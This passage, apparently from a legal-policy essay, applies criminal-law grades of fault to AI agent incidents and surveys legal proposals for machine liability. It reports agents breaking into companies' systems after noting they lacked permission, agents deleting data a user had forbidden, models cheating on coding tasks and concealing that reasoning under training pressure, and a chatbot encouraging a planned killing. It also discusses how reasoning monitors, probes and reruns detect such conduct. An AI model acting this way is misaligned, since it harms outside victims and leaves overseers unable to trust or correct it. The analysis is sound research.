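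| It never considered the matter, but would have seen the danger if asked | recklessness | negligence | yes |
| The software cut the history without involving the model | no fault | no fault | no |

Only Robinson's approach separates the three agents at fault. Developers need that distinction because an agent that arranges its own ignorance has a far more serious defect than one that writes careless summaries. Reviewers using DeepMind's division would miss this defect if they looked only at the deletion, because an agent that has lost the instruction does not know it is doing what the user forbade, and its reasoning at that point is honest. Reviewers can detect the plan only if the developer keeps the history from before compaction and the model's reasoning while it wrote the summary.

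The measurements can show that the model dropped an instruction, but not whether it expected to. An investigator could stop the session just before compaction, ask the model which instructions it expects its summary to lose, and compare the answer with the summary it writes.

A separate category is useful as a supplement. The summaries dropped the instruction in 75 of Wang and colleagues' 100 sessions, but unapproved deletions followed in only 28 of those. A developer that recorded only harm would miss the other 47 sessions.

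### Handing over a task and keeping notes

An agent can keep a sub-agent ignorant just as it can keep its own later self ignorant. Suppose the power-grid agent knows that a line is due for repair and tells a sub-agent to rebalance the load without mentioning it. Robinson presents his rule as an extension of the one for people who use an innocent person to commit a crime, so it easily covers this case. The main agent acted purposely if it withheld the warning to cause an outage, and recklessly if it noticed the danger but didn't pass on the warning. If it believed that the sub-agent could read the whole conversation, it made a mistake of fact, which is reasonable if its instructions implied that the sub-agent could. If the developer's form for assigning tasks has no room for warnings, the omission is mostly the developer's fault. The sub-agent may also be negligent if it could have checked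 the repair records with a single query.

Part of Chen's study comes close to testing delegation, because one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. There were only 15 runs of each kind, but the gap is large, and GLM's weights were the same in both. An investigator who looked only at the model that sent the forbidden email would blame the wrong model.

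Agents also forget between sessions. Suppose a coding agent discovers that the address labelled "test database" leads to the live one, stops in time, and finishes without writing this down. The next session starts without that knowledge and wipes the database. If the first session had a notes file and knew that later sessions would rely on it, leaving the discovery out was at least negligent, and reckless if it considered the danger. If it had nowhere to write, it had no choice about leaving the discovery unrecorded. The second session is like Decina if each seizure had erased his memory of having seizures, in which case he could hardly be blamed for driving.

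Keeping notes seems to help. Wang and colleagues also studied 126 constraints that arose naturally in coding tasks, and found that in some sessions the agent had restated the constraint as it worked, so it reappeared later in the history. A crude method that kept only the last five turns retained 17.5% of the natural constraints, compared with at most 0.4% of constraints that the researchers had planted once in other histories. Storing everything is not an adequate substitute for notes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that saving the full history to a file did not consistently beat an ordinary summary, although it compared task performance rather than obedience to instructions.

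### Incapacities that come from training

Compaction is more like sleep than drunkenness in that an agent on a long enough task cannot avoid it. In *State v. Gooze* (1951), a driver with a history of blackouts had killed a pedestrian. The New Jersey court reasoned that a person is not liable for what he does while asleep, but is responsible for letting himself fall asleep at the wheel. An agent can likewise be at fault for failing to prepare for compaction if it knows that compaction is coming and has some control over what information survives.

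Most of a model's incapacities involve no such earlier choice. A model that habitually leaves the user's restrictions out of its summaries, or never thinks to warn a sub-agent, does so because of its training. Robinson discusses a milder version of this problem in the case of addiction. To be at fault for a crime he commits years later, an addict would have had to foresee, when he first took the drug, that he would become addicted, lose control and commit that crime. Robinson thinks this so unlikely that the addict should usually keep his defence. A model did not even make a choice like the addict's first use of the drug. It is closer to the passenger with vodka in his soda, and the developer is closer to the flight attendant.

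The fault therefore traces back to the developer, whose state of mind before release can be graded in the same way. A developer that had no reason to suspect its software of discarding instructions might not be at fault. One that has seen measurements like those of Chen or of Wang and colleagues is in Decina's position when it lets an agent work unattended on someone's inbox. The compactors Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of planted instructions on average. Precautions take little computation. Chen reduced violations to zero by adding the rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words, though the method still failed in some harder tests. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of the user's restrictions by extracting them and storing them apart from the summary.

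The fault may lie with a developer other than the one that trained the model. OpenClaw can run on other companies' models, so whoever wrote its compaction step or set the length of its summaries may be more to blame than the model's maker. An agent would rarely be at fault for an incapacity that came from training. An exception would be an agent that helped select its successor's training examples and left out the ones that teach a model to stop and ask.

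## How reliably the grades can be told apart

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic changed its verdict on its models' attacks on three companies from an arguably reasonable mistake to recklessness, two grades higher. A finer scale is of little use if reviewers' judgments can shift that much. Lawyers have the same problem with juries, and psychologists have tested how well people can tell the grades apart.

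### Sorting John's state of mind

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, ran the first comprehensive experiments on whether ordinary people can use the *Model Penal Code*'s categories. They wrote thirty short stories about a man named John who causes some harm, with five versions of each that differ only in his state of mind. In one story, two cyclists crash into planks that John has dropped on a bike trail. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there to get on with his carpentry, although he is aware of a substantial risk to cyclists. Each of the 1,326 American adults who took part read only one version of a given story, so nobody could compare versions.

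In one experiment, 201 people read stories with the legal definitions beside them and picked the definition that fitted each one. They correctly identified purpose 78% of the time, blamelessness 88%, knowledge 50%, negligence 48% and recklessness 40%. Guessing among the five options would have scored 20%, so they did better than chance on the middle grades, but they classed reckless conduct as knowing slightly more often (42%) than as reckless. Nine criminal-law professors sorted all 150 versions of the stories and got 84% right, which suggests that the stories were clear and that training helps.

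Other participants rated from 0 to 9 how much punishment John deserved. They consistently rated purpose above negligence and negligence above blamelessness, however bad the harm was. Their ratings for knowledge and recklessness differed reliably in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six the reckless John received the higher rating. It made little difference whether they saw the definitions once, had them on screen throughout, or practised sorting first.

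The wording may have caused some of this. The reckless versions mentioned John's choice to go ahead and the knowing versions did not, which could make recklessness sound worse. Some also described the harm as very likely, which is easy to confuse with almost certain. In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) rewrote the definitions, and later the stories as well, and tested them on 1,613 more people. Accuracy on recklessness rose to 59% at best. The most effective change was to say John realised there was "some risk", rather than that the harm was "very likely", which raised accuracy from 42% to 70%.

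Better sorting did not change the punishments. With the rewritten definitions, the average punishment ratings were 5.7 for purpose, 4.9 for knowledge, 4.8 for recklessness, 3.4 for negligence and 1.4 for no fault. Even when people can see the difference between knowledge and recklessness, they seem not to think it matters much. The law sometimes punishes the two very differently. In Colorado, a knowing killing can bring up to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one may bring only probation.

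Ginther and colleagues also published how often people chose each label for each kind of story under the rewritten definitions. Adding up those figures shows how well people would do if they only had to put a story on the correct side of one boundary. The last column estimates how often two people choosing independently would give a story the same label if the grades on either side of that boundary were merged. With no labels merged, the estimate is 50%.

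| Boundary | Stories of the higher grade on the correct side | Stories of the lower grade on the correct side | Agreement if the two grades are merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and knowledge | 81% | 93% | 55% |
| Knowledge and recklessness | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| Recklessness and negligence | 89% | 73% | 57% |
| Negligence and no fault | 90% | 78% | 57% |

People distinguish knowledge from recklessness only slightly better than chance. DeepMind's scheme, read literally, draws the line between misalignment and mistake at this boundary. Merging any two labels raises agreement, so a gain alone proves nothing, but merging knowledge and recklessness raises it about twice as much as any other merger. The estimates are probably low throughout, because people tend to misread a confusing story in the same way.

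Older studies disagree about whether people can distinguish the middle grades, knowledge and recklessness. Psychologists at the University of Washington found in 1992 that 46 students could reliably separate only intent from negligence, with or without jury instructions. At about the same time, Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley found that people punished knowledge more than recklessness for every offence they tested. But their participants saw all the versions of a case together, which made the differences obvious. This makes the study a weaker guide to jurors, who see only one case. A developer could make the differences clear to its reviewers in the same way, by giving them worked examples of the same incident at each grade.

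People also distinguish intention from lesser states less reliably when they judge a fuller case. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley about an employer who sent a man to do an emergency repair that electrocuted him. When the story presented the employer as reckless, 35% of participants said he had acted intentionally, even when he had put the chance of injury at only 3%.

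All these stories state or strongly hint at what John was thinking, information that a reviewer of a real incident rarely has. The results also cover only people's beliefs about what would happen, not about existing facts, such as whether they had permission. Participants judged alone, without deliberating as jurors do.

### The effect of offering another word

How people understand "knowingly" also depends on which other words are available. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) reports experiments from 2017 in which online participants acted as jurors in the case of a car thief. The thief was fleeing the police at about ninety miles an hour when he crossed to the wrong side of a highway and killed a driver coming round a bend. The account described only what he did, so the jurors had to infer what he was thinking.

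When the choice was between "knowingly" and "not knowingly", 73% of participants said that the thief had caused the death knowingly. When the options were "knowingly", "recklessly" and "neither", 17% chose "knowingly" and 80% chose "recklessly". Both groups were given the same facts and the same definition of "knowingly". The second group may simply have picked the better of two labels, so Mott and Solomon ran another version with separate yes-or-no questions. In this version, 58% said "knowingly" when that was the only question, and 34% did when participants were also asked about recklessness.

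In a further experiment, participants who read about recklessness used "knowingly" more sparingly even though they could not attribute recklessness to anyone. Participants likewise used "recklessly" more sparingly after reading about negligence. Mott and Solomon explain this by proposing that each word has a broad and a narrow meaning, and that a contrasting word brings out the narrow one. Based on the answers to the yes-or-no questions, a jury of six that didn't deliberate would unanimously find knowledge 4% of the time without the contrast and 0.1% of the time with it.

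When an incident report form offers only "the system knew" and "the system did not know", reviewers will probably record many reckless cases as knowing. If the developer later adds a box for recklessness, its count of knowing harm will fall even if its models behave as before. Anyone comparing two companies' figures for misalignment would need to know which options their reviewers had.

### Whether there is a difference to find

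Knowledge and recklessness may differ in the person who acts even if observers confuse them. For *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain* (2017), Vilares, Wesley and colleagues scanned people's brains while they decided whether to carry a hypothetical suitcase that might contain contraband. Participants were certain of the contents in some decisions and faced only a risk in others. An algorithm trained on the scans could predict with high accuracy which of the two situations a person was in. Its success depended on the size of the risk and on how much the person knew about it. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, a later article on the legal implications by three of the researchers (Jones, Montague and Yaffe), reports that the order in which participants received the information also mattered, and it lists many cautions.

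The experiment is a proof of principle and little help to a court, because no one scans a defendant's brain during the crime. It also doesn't show that the difference has moral weight, since an algorithm might separate certainty from risk in the brain just as it might separate red from green. With an AI model, however, a developer can record the internal activations as the model acts.

### What courts have to go on

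Jurors have to decide what someone was thinking months or years before the trial. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) points out that how jurors do this under legal instructions matters legally, but that little empirical research has examined it. In most American trials the defendant does not testify, and a defendant who does has a strong motive to lie.

Juries therefore reason from conduct and circumstances. A man who buys poison, researches the dose and raises his wife's life insurance probably meant to kill her. Warnings are good evidence that a defendant was aware of a risk, and hiding evidence suggests that he knew he had done wrong. Jurors may also infer that a person intended the ordinary consequences of what he did, but they don't have to. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the jury could have understood an instruction on this point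 as shifting the burden of proof to the defendant.

The federal rules of evidence let prosecutors use a defendant's other acts to show that he knew something or was not mistaken. They may not use those acts to show that he has a bad character and so probably committed the crime. For example, a shopkeeper who has accepted stolen phones from the same supplier three times would have trouble claiming he didn't know that the phones in a fourth delivery were stolen.

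Investigators of an AI agent can examine its conduct too, but they can also read its chain of thought, question it afterwards, probe its activations, and run it again with one fact changed.

### Reading the reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the closest thing to a diary written during the act, and it often reveals more than the act does. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a monitor reading one model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on coding tasks, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. They also found that when training penalised thoughts that revealed cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped writing those thoughts down.

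Omissions from the reasoning are much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Those models are well over a year old, and the tasks were simple enough that a model had no need to write out how it used the hint. A model that has to plan a long attack may need to write more.

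When an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a danger, telling recklessness from negligence depends on how often the agent mentions the dangers it notices. Suppose investigators think the agent is equally likely to have noticed the danger or not, and that it mentions 25% of the dangers it notices. If its reasoning doesn't mention the danger, the chance that it noticed falls only from 50% to 43%. If it mentioned 90% of the dangers it noticed, the chance would fall to 9%. A reviewer can therefore infer recklessness from a written warning with some confidence, but cannot infer negligence from silence without knowing how often the model mentions the dangers it notices.

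OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which is bad news for telling the grades apart. Reviewers could grade Astra's attacks in the UK tests largely because it wrote down its doubts about whether it had permission. If later models write down fewer such doubts, reviewers who rely on text will tend to grade reckless acts as careless, and the models' record will seem to improve.

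### Asking the model afterwards

A model's later account of its motives is unreliable for the same reasons as a defendant's testimony, and for others. If the earlier reasoning is no longer in the model's context, the account can only be a reconstruction from the record, as a stranger's would be. In Khurdi's office tasks, some models reported refusing a change they had just made.

To get better accounts from models, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to add a report to each answer on whether it had complied with its instructions (*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 2025). The training rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission did not reduce the reward for the answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of responses. Because that figure includes responses with nothing to confess, the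 share of breaches that went unconfessed must be higher.

A model's confession is good evidence of what it did but weaker evidence of its grade of fault, because a model that recognises a breach when asked about it may not have recognised it at the time. If an agent deletes a folder and later admits that it should have checked first, the admission describes negligence, but a reckless agent could truthfully say the same thing. It is more useful to ask what the agent thought would happen, especially if the answer includes something investigators can check, such as the step at which the agent first saw a warning.

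### Probing the activations

A probe can detect a danger that the model represented internally but that never appeared in its chain of thought. It does little to show purpose, because an agent that aims to cause an outage and one that only expects it both represent the outage.

Probes also make errors, and these matter more when awareness is rare. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the runs in which the agent was aware of a risk and 10% of the runs in which it was not. If the agent was aware in one out of five harmful runs, then out of 100 harmful runs the probe will flag 18 correctly and 8 wrongly. About 31% of the flagged runs would therefore be cases of negligence or no fault. That error rate is acceptable for choosing which transcripts to study, but too high for settling a grade.

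### Running the agent again with one fact changed

Reruns are the best evidence of a model's purpose, and they can also show how much weight it gives to a harm. Suppose investigators rerun the power-grid agents' control-room scenario, stating the chance of an outage in the prompt as 1%, 20% or 99% in different runs and keeping the gain from rerouting at 5 units.

| Agent | Stated chance 1% | Stated chance 20% | Stated chance 99% |
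|---|---|---|---|
| A, which wants the outage | may not bother | reroutes | reroutes |
| B, which gives the outage no weight | reroutes | reroutes | reroutes |
| C, if it counts an outage as a loss of 20 | reroutes | reroutes | stops |
| An agent that counts the full loss of 1,000 | stops | stops | stops |

A is the only agent that becomes keener as the danger grows. D, which only failed to look, probably belongs in the last row.

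The pattern across reruns shows an agent's priorities but not what it believed in the run that caused the harm. An agent with B's indifference might have thought the line was sound in that run. It would then have been negligent or faultless there, however alarming its behaviour in the others. Prosecutors have the same problem with the shopkeeper's other deliveries, so investigators need evidence of what the agent had read and written before it acted. A model that suspects a test may also behave better in the reruns than it did originally, and a stated probability could raise that suspicion because prompts rarely include one.

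The four kinds of evidence bear on different grades.

| Evidence | Purpose | Knowledge and recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | strong if the model writes that it wants the harm | strong if it mentions the risk, stronger if it gives a figure | weak, since silence proves little |
| Later report | weak, unless other evidence confirms it | moderate, if it names a step that investigators can check | moderate, for what the model could recognise when asked |
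| Probes | weak | moderate for awareness, weak for how probable the harm seemed | moderate, if a reliable probe finds nothing |
| Reruns | strong, if the model does not suspect a test | strong for its priorities, weak for its belief at the time | strong for whether it could have noticed |

### Three steps or four

The juror experiments and the evidence about models both suggest that knowledge is hard to tell apart from recklessness. People struggle to separate the two even when a story nearly states which one applies. For a model, the difference depends on the probability it assigned to the harm, and different ways of measuring that probability can give very different figures for the same act.

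The boundary between awareness and unawareness is easier to draw reliably. Mock jurors put 89% of reckless stories and 73% of negligent ones on the correct side of it. A written warning, a probe and a rerun with a reminder can all provide evidence of whether a model was aware of the risk. Mock jurors found the purpose boundary easy because the stories told them what the character wanted. It will be harder to draw with a real model, though investigators can test for purpose by rerunning the model, which courts can't do with a defendant.

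A scale of purpose, awareness and negligence, with "no fault" below them, would therefore work better than four grades when several reviewers have to apply the labels. Agents B and C would get the same label, which would no longer show that B was 99% sure of the outage. But a reviewer can write an estimate of the agent's credence beside the label, as a range where the methods disagree, and "awareness, 95–99%" is more informative than "knowledge". Where an agent has written that the harm is certain, reviewers don't need a sharp boundary between knowledge and recklessness.

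The three-step scale will probably work less well than the juror figures suggest, because Ginther and colleagues took the word "unjustified" out of their definitions of recklessness and negligence and wrote stories in which John's reasons were plainly not good enough. Coding agents often have fairly good reasons for the risks they take, so reviewers may agree that an agent saw a risk but disagree about whether it should have taken it. A form should treat these as separate questions.

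Evidence will also often be missing. If a transcript doesn't show whether the model was aware of the risk, a reviewer who must choose between awareness and negligence will have to guess, and will tend to guess in the model's favour. The form needs a box for "undetermined", and a developer should count how often reviewers tick it. If that count rises from one model to the next while the number of reckless cases falls, the most likely explanation is that the newer model writes less in its transcripts.

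## What legal scholars propose for harm done by autonomous systems

A developer's incident form has no legal force, and when an AI system harms an outsider, a prosecutor or victim needs somebody to hold liable. Legal scholars disagree about whether the system's own state of mind should count. A few would grade the system's fault, while most would grade the fault of the people behind it. Scholars in the larger group disagree about how far the system's conduct can be evidence of those people's fault.

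### Holding the machine liable

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), by the Israeli criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy, proposes holding an AI system directly liable if it does a prohibited act with the required state of mind. This would not reduce anyone else's guilt. Hallevy also keeps two familiar grounds for holding people liable. Someone who uses an AI system as a tool for a crime is guilty of that crime, and a developer is liable for a crime that they should have foreseen as a natural and probable consequence of their work.

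He argues that criminal law requires only an act and a state of mind. On his account, knowing a fact means taking in data about it and understanding the data, which a machine with cameras and software can do. Intending a result means aiming for it, which a program can also do. A few offences require an emotion such as hatred, and he accepts that machines may be unable to commit those. By his test, the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems after noting they had no permission committed a crime.

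A test that counts analysing data as understanding it may be too easy to pass, because a spam filter that deletes a hospital's message would then know what it has deleted. It is also unclear who the defendant would be. Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that if a court punished one instance of a model, the user could continue in a new chat, and if it punished the whole model, it would also punish every instance that had done nothing wrong. Idaho and Utah have already ruled out prosecuting AI systems by passing laws that deny them legal personhood, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*.

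The English case *R v Chail* (2023) shows what a court would have to decide if it did grade the machine's fault. A mentally ill man told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." He later entered royal grounds with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human friend who wrote those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts treat even slight encouragement as enough. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and a chatbot that had only learned to agree with its user might not have represented a killing at all. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

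Ryan Abbott, who proposed judging a machine's accidents by negligence, and the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch take a more cautious look at punishing AI in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus on "hard" AI crime, which is harm that would be criminal if a person did it but that nobody can trace to a particular person's fault. They think a machine might be able to meet a mental-state requirement. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that a person who intends a result tracks his progress and adjusts his behaviour to bring it about, which a machine can also do without feeling anything.

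Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decide against punishing machines. They worry that convictions would muddle the message criminal law sends, and that giving machines duties may lead people to give them rights. They would rather expand civil liability and make somebody register as the person responsible for a system, with criminal penalties for neglecting that role. But the registered person may have no more control than anyone else over what an agent does overnight, so the scheme is fair only if the duties are ones that person can carry out, such as keeping logs or cutting the agent off from the internet. By contrast, Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor, whose work Krook discusses, propose a punitive regime for AI agents, separate from criminal law, to deter the agents themselves.

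### Judging the people behind the machine

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that a company could escape liability by letting an AI program do a harmful act. Criminal law, copyright and defamation often make liability depend on a person's intention, and AI programs, at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way that humans do. Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards instead. These include reasonable care, strict liability, and a presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

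Ayres and Balkin's clearest example is defamation. An American public figure who sues for libel has to show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody could show this of a model that invents a criminal record for a senator. But the rule exists to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing people, a concern that doesn't apply to a program. Ayres and Balkin would treat the output like a defective product and ask whether the companies involved had reduced the risk, for example by installing filters.

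The premise that programs lack intentions looks weaker after 2026, because agents have written out plans, noted that they lacked permission and gone ahead. Ayres and Balkin could drop the premise and keep most of their conclusion, because objective standards would still give companies good incentives. Those standards are harder to extend to criminal punishment. A civil court can presume that a company intended what it should have foreseen, but after *Sandstrom*, an American criminal court may not tell a jury to presume the same of a defendant.

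Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, keep the term "intent" but change what it refers to. They argue that legal intent has never described a person's actual mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. American statutes also let software bind a company to a contract that no human has reviewed. If courts attribute intent in this way for such purposes, they can treat a machine's conduct as intentional when they decide whom a contract binds or what a company should have guarded against.

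Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether agents behave in the ways from which courts infer purpose. In the first, an agent had to set up a working web server while the environment failed in up to four ways, such as missing components and corrupted settings. In fifty trials it never switched to a different goal, and it nearly always tried a new approach instead of repeating a failed command. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times, and invented budget ceilings and costs that their instructions had not mentioned. These results are fair evidence of purpose towards the assigned task and towards deception that serves it, but not of what an agent believes about harm to outsiders, on which knowledge and recklessness depend.

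Gervais and Nay locate the fault in the decision to deploy an AI system. They do not consider the system itself guilty, because they think punishment makes sense only for something that can be blamed. A company that releases an agent into finance or health care without adequate safeguards, knowing that such agents pursue their goals in ways nobody fully controls, may be reckless even if it did not foresee the particular harm. As evidence about agents accumulates, Gervais and Nay expect courts to treat more of these decisions as reckless and to reserve negligence for risks that nobody has yet documented. They also think a company that declines to run available stress tests may be wilfully blind.

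Published research on a risk does not by itself show that a defendant knew about it. If fifty papers describe a risk and the defendant has read none of them, he was negligent rather than reckless. Knowing in general that agents sometimes misbehave is not enough for recklessness either, since every deployer knows that, just as every carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash.

Asking about a particular precaution is more useful. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance that its agents will escape from a hacking test, expects an escape to do 1,000 units of damage, and could cut the last outside connection for 5 units. Leaving the connection open has an expected loss of 20 units. A developer that saw this and left it open was reckless, whether the escaped agents were malicious or confused.

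Mukherjee and Chang's scheme gives more weight to the machine's behaviour. A court would examine how strongly a system pursued a goal as a proxy for intent, what it predicted as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. The court would then map who influenced whom and divide the fault among developers, companies that adapted the model, deployers and users. The machine would never be a defendant. They compare this to Roman law, under which nobody could sue a slave, but his master was liable for the slave's business dealings up to the value of the fund the slave managed, or in full if the master had ordered the deal.

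In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for any copying, and the developer can point to the system's many lawful uses. A court that looked at how the system chose its methods and what restraints it had might be able to tell whether the user or the developer could have prevented the copying.

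These proxies roughly match purpose, awareness and negligence, so evidence that a developer gathers to grade its agents could also be used in such a case. The weak step is inferring a person's fault from what the machine intended or foresaw. The Hugging Face agents were intent on getting in, but it would be wrong to infer that anybody at OpenAI wanted them to. An agent may also foresee a harm that no human foresaw. Safety design is better evidence of human fault because people choose it.

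### Companies as a precedent

Courts already convict companies, which have no minds of their own. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), railway managers had paid illegal rebates on shipments of sugar. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction, attributing to it the purposes of the people who acted for it. The justices reasoned that companies did most of the country's interstate business, and that exempting them would remove the only effective way to control that business.

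American federal courts attribute to a company the crimes an employee commits within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee can be junior, and the company has no automatic defence if he disobeyed orders. In 1972 a court upheld the Hilton hotel chain's conviction over a purchasing agent's threat to a supplier, even though the threat was against company policy. The traditional English rule, which Krook describes, is much narrower because it requires guilt in someone senior enough to represent the company's "controlling mind and will". If AI agents counted as employees, the American rule would cover many more of their acts than the English one.

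Courts can also treat the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals. The jury could add together what different employees knew about the withdrawals and about the duty to report them. But the offence also required wilfulness, which the jury had to find in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties, not in the employees' combined knowledge.

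Rules for attributing knowledge to a company depend on its employees, whom companies are replacing with software. If a bank used machines instead of tellers, there might be no person whose knowledge a court could attribute to it, even though its computers recorded every withdrawal. Diamantis addresses this problem in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that when a man with memory loss relies on a notebook, its contents are among his beliefs. Diamantis treats a company's algorithms in a similar way, so that what they register can count as what the company knows. In later work, he proposes attributing an algorithm's conduct to a company that controls the algorithm and benefits from it.

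His best argument is that a company could otherwise protect itself by automating the jobs in which employees might learn something incriminating. The obvious objection is that a company could then be guilty of a knowing crime even though no one who worked there knew any of the facts. Courts that pool the knowledge of employees have already accepted something close to this, though in those cases each fact was known to at least one person. Gervais and Nay take a more modest lesson from the precedent and ask only what the company and its people knew about the risks of the agent they deployed.

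Gervais and Nay note that the laws of several American states allow an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A prosecutor could charge such a company, since it is a legal person, but might find no employee whose state of mind the court could attribute to it.

### Krook's twenty outcomes

Krook tried to measure how often anyone would be liable under existing law, mostly English law. In his scenarios, an AI agent plans a crime and hires people through online job platforms to do the physical work. For example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up a pyramid scheme. Krook combined five such scenarios with four possible defendants.

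| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a lawful instruction | no | no | no | depends on knowledge |
| The user intends the crime | yes | no | possibly, for criminal negligence | depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | no | no | unlikely | depends on knowledge |
| A group of users instructs the agent | depends on intent | no | unlikely | depends on knowledge |
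| Several agents instruct one another | depends on intent | no | very unlikely | depends on knowledge |

Of the twenty outcomes, he counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. The total of ten is right only if two of the three "unlikely" developers count as conditional, so the split is a little arbitrary. The nine also make the gap look larger than it is, because five of them concern the agent itself, which existing law never treats as a defendant. For the people and companies involved, only four of the fifteen outcomes carry no liability.

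It would be more informative to count the scenarios in which a victim may find nobody to hold liable. When an agent exceeds a lawful instruction, the only possible defendant is a hired worker who knew what was going on. If the agent told each worker only about his own errand, there is no defendant. The 2026 breaches most resemble the scenario in which an agent exceeds a lawful instruction, and they involved no hired workers.

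Krook proposes filling the gap with strict liability for users and workers who take commonly known risks, and a new offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. Under his scheme, someone could be prosecuted in more cases, but developers that had taken every sensible precaution would be convicted along with those that had taken none.

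### The computer-crime statute after the breaches

The attack on Hugging Face shows how far apart the proposals are, because each asks for different evidence about the same event.

| Proposal | Whose fault it grades | What it would ask about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hallevy | the machine's, alongside people's | whether the agents knew that they had no permission |
| Abbott and Sarch | people's | whether a registered person had neglected a duty |
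| Ayres and Balkin | people's conduct, by an objective standard | whether OpenAI had isolated its test with reasonable care |
| Gervais and Nay | people's | whether OpenAI was aware that agents might escape, and ran the test anyway |
| Mukherjee and Chang | people's, using the machine's behaviour as a proxy | what the agents' plans and safeguards reveal about OpenAI's choices |
| Diamantis | the company's, including its algorithms | whether the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's own |

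American prosecutors would have to work with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The legal exposure that Cohen and colleagues describe for companies depends on the act's provision on recklessly causing damage. Recklessness alone would not satisfy that provision, because the access must still be intentional.

| Element | The agents that joined the attack | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional access | purpose | no sign of purpose or knowledge |
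| Lack of authorisation | knowledge, for the agents quoted | no reason to consider it, if it did not expect the access |
| Damage | recklessness or negligence, on thin evidence | arguably recklessness |

The agents come closer to meeting the elements than the company does, but the statute does not apply to them. Diamantis's approach would solve the prosecutor's problem by treating the agents' purpose as OpenAI's. A court might still doubt whether agents trying to pass a test were working for the company's benefit.

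The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not remove the difficulty. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. A court upheld his conviction although he had meant only for the program to enter other people's machines, not to damage them. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker had chosen to send a remote update that allegedly damaged a customer's car. No developer in the 2026 incidents is known to have chosen to enter the victims' systems.

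Former prosecutors disagree about how hard it would be to prosecute a company for what its AI agents do. In *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, Michael Zweiback said that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that legal experts at a congressional panel in October similarly cautioned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

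The FBI's director, Kash Patel, described an even higher threshold of fault. At a congressional hearing in September, he said the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". Taken literally, that covers only purpose, so it would exclude a company that knew its agents would probably break out. But he was answering a senator's questions about where to spend resources, and his answer doesn't change the statute. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

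No court had issued a relevant ruling when Cohen and colleagues wrote in early August, and the FBI had announced no investigation of the breaches when the Los Angeles Times published the report on 24 September. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down the risk assessment behind every decision to reduce a safeguard, because this record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It would also prove that the company knew about the risk, so its defence would depend entirely on showing that the risk was worth taking.

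### Bills in Congress

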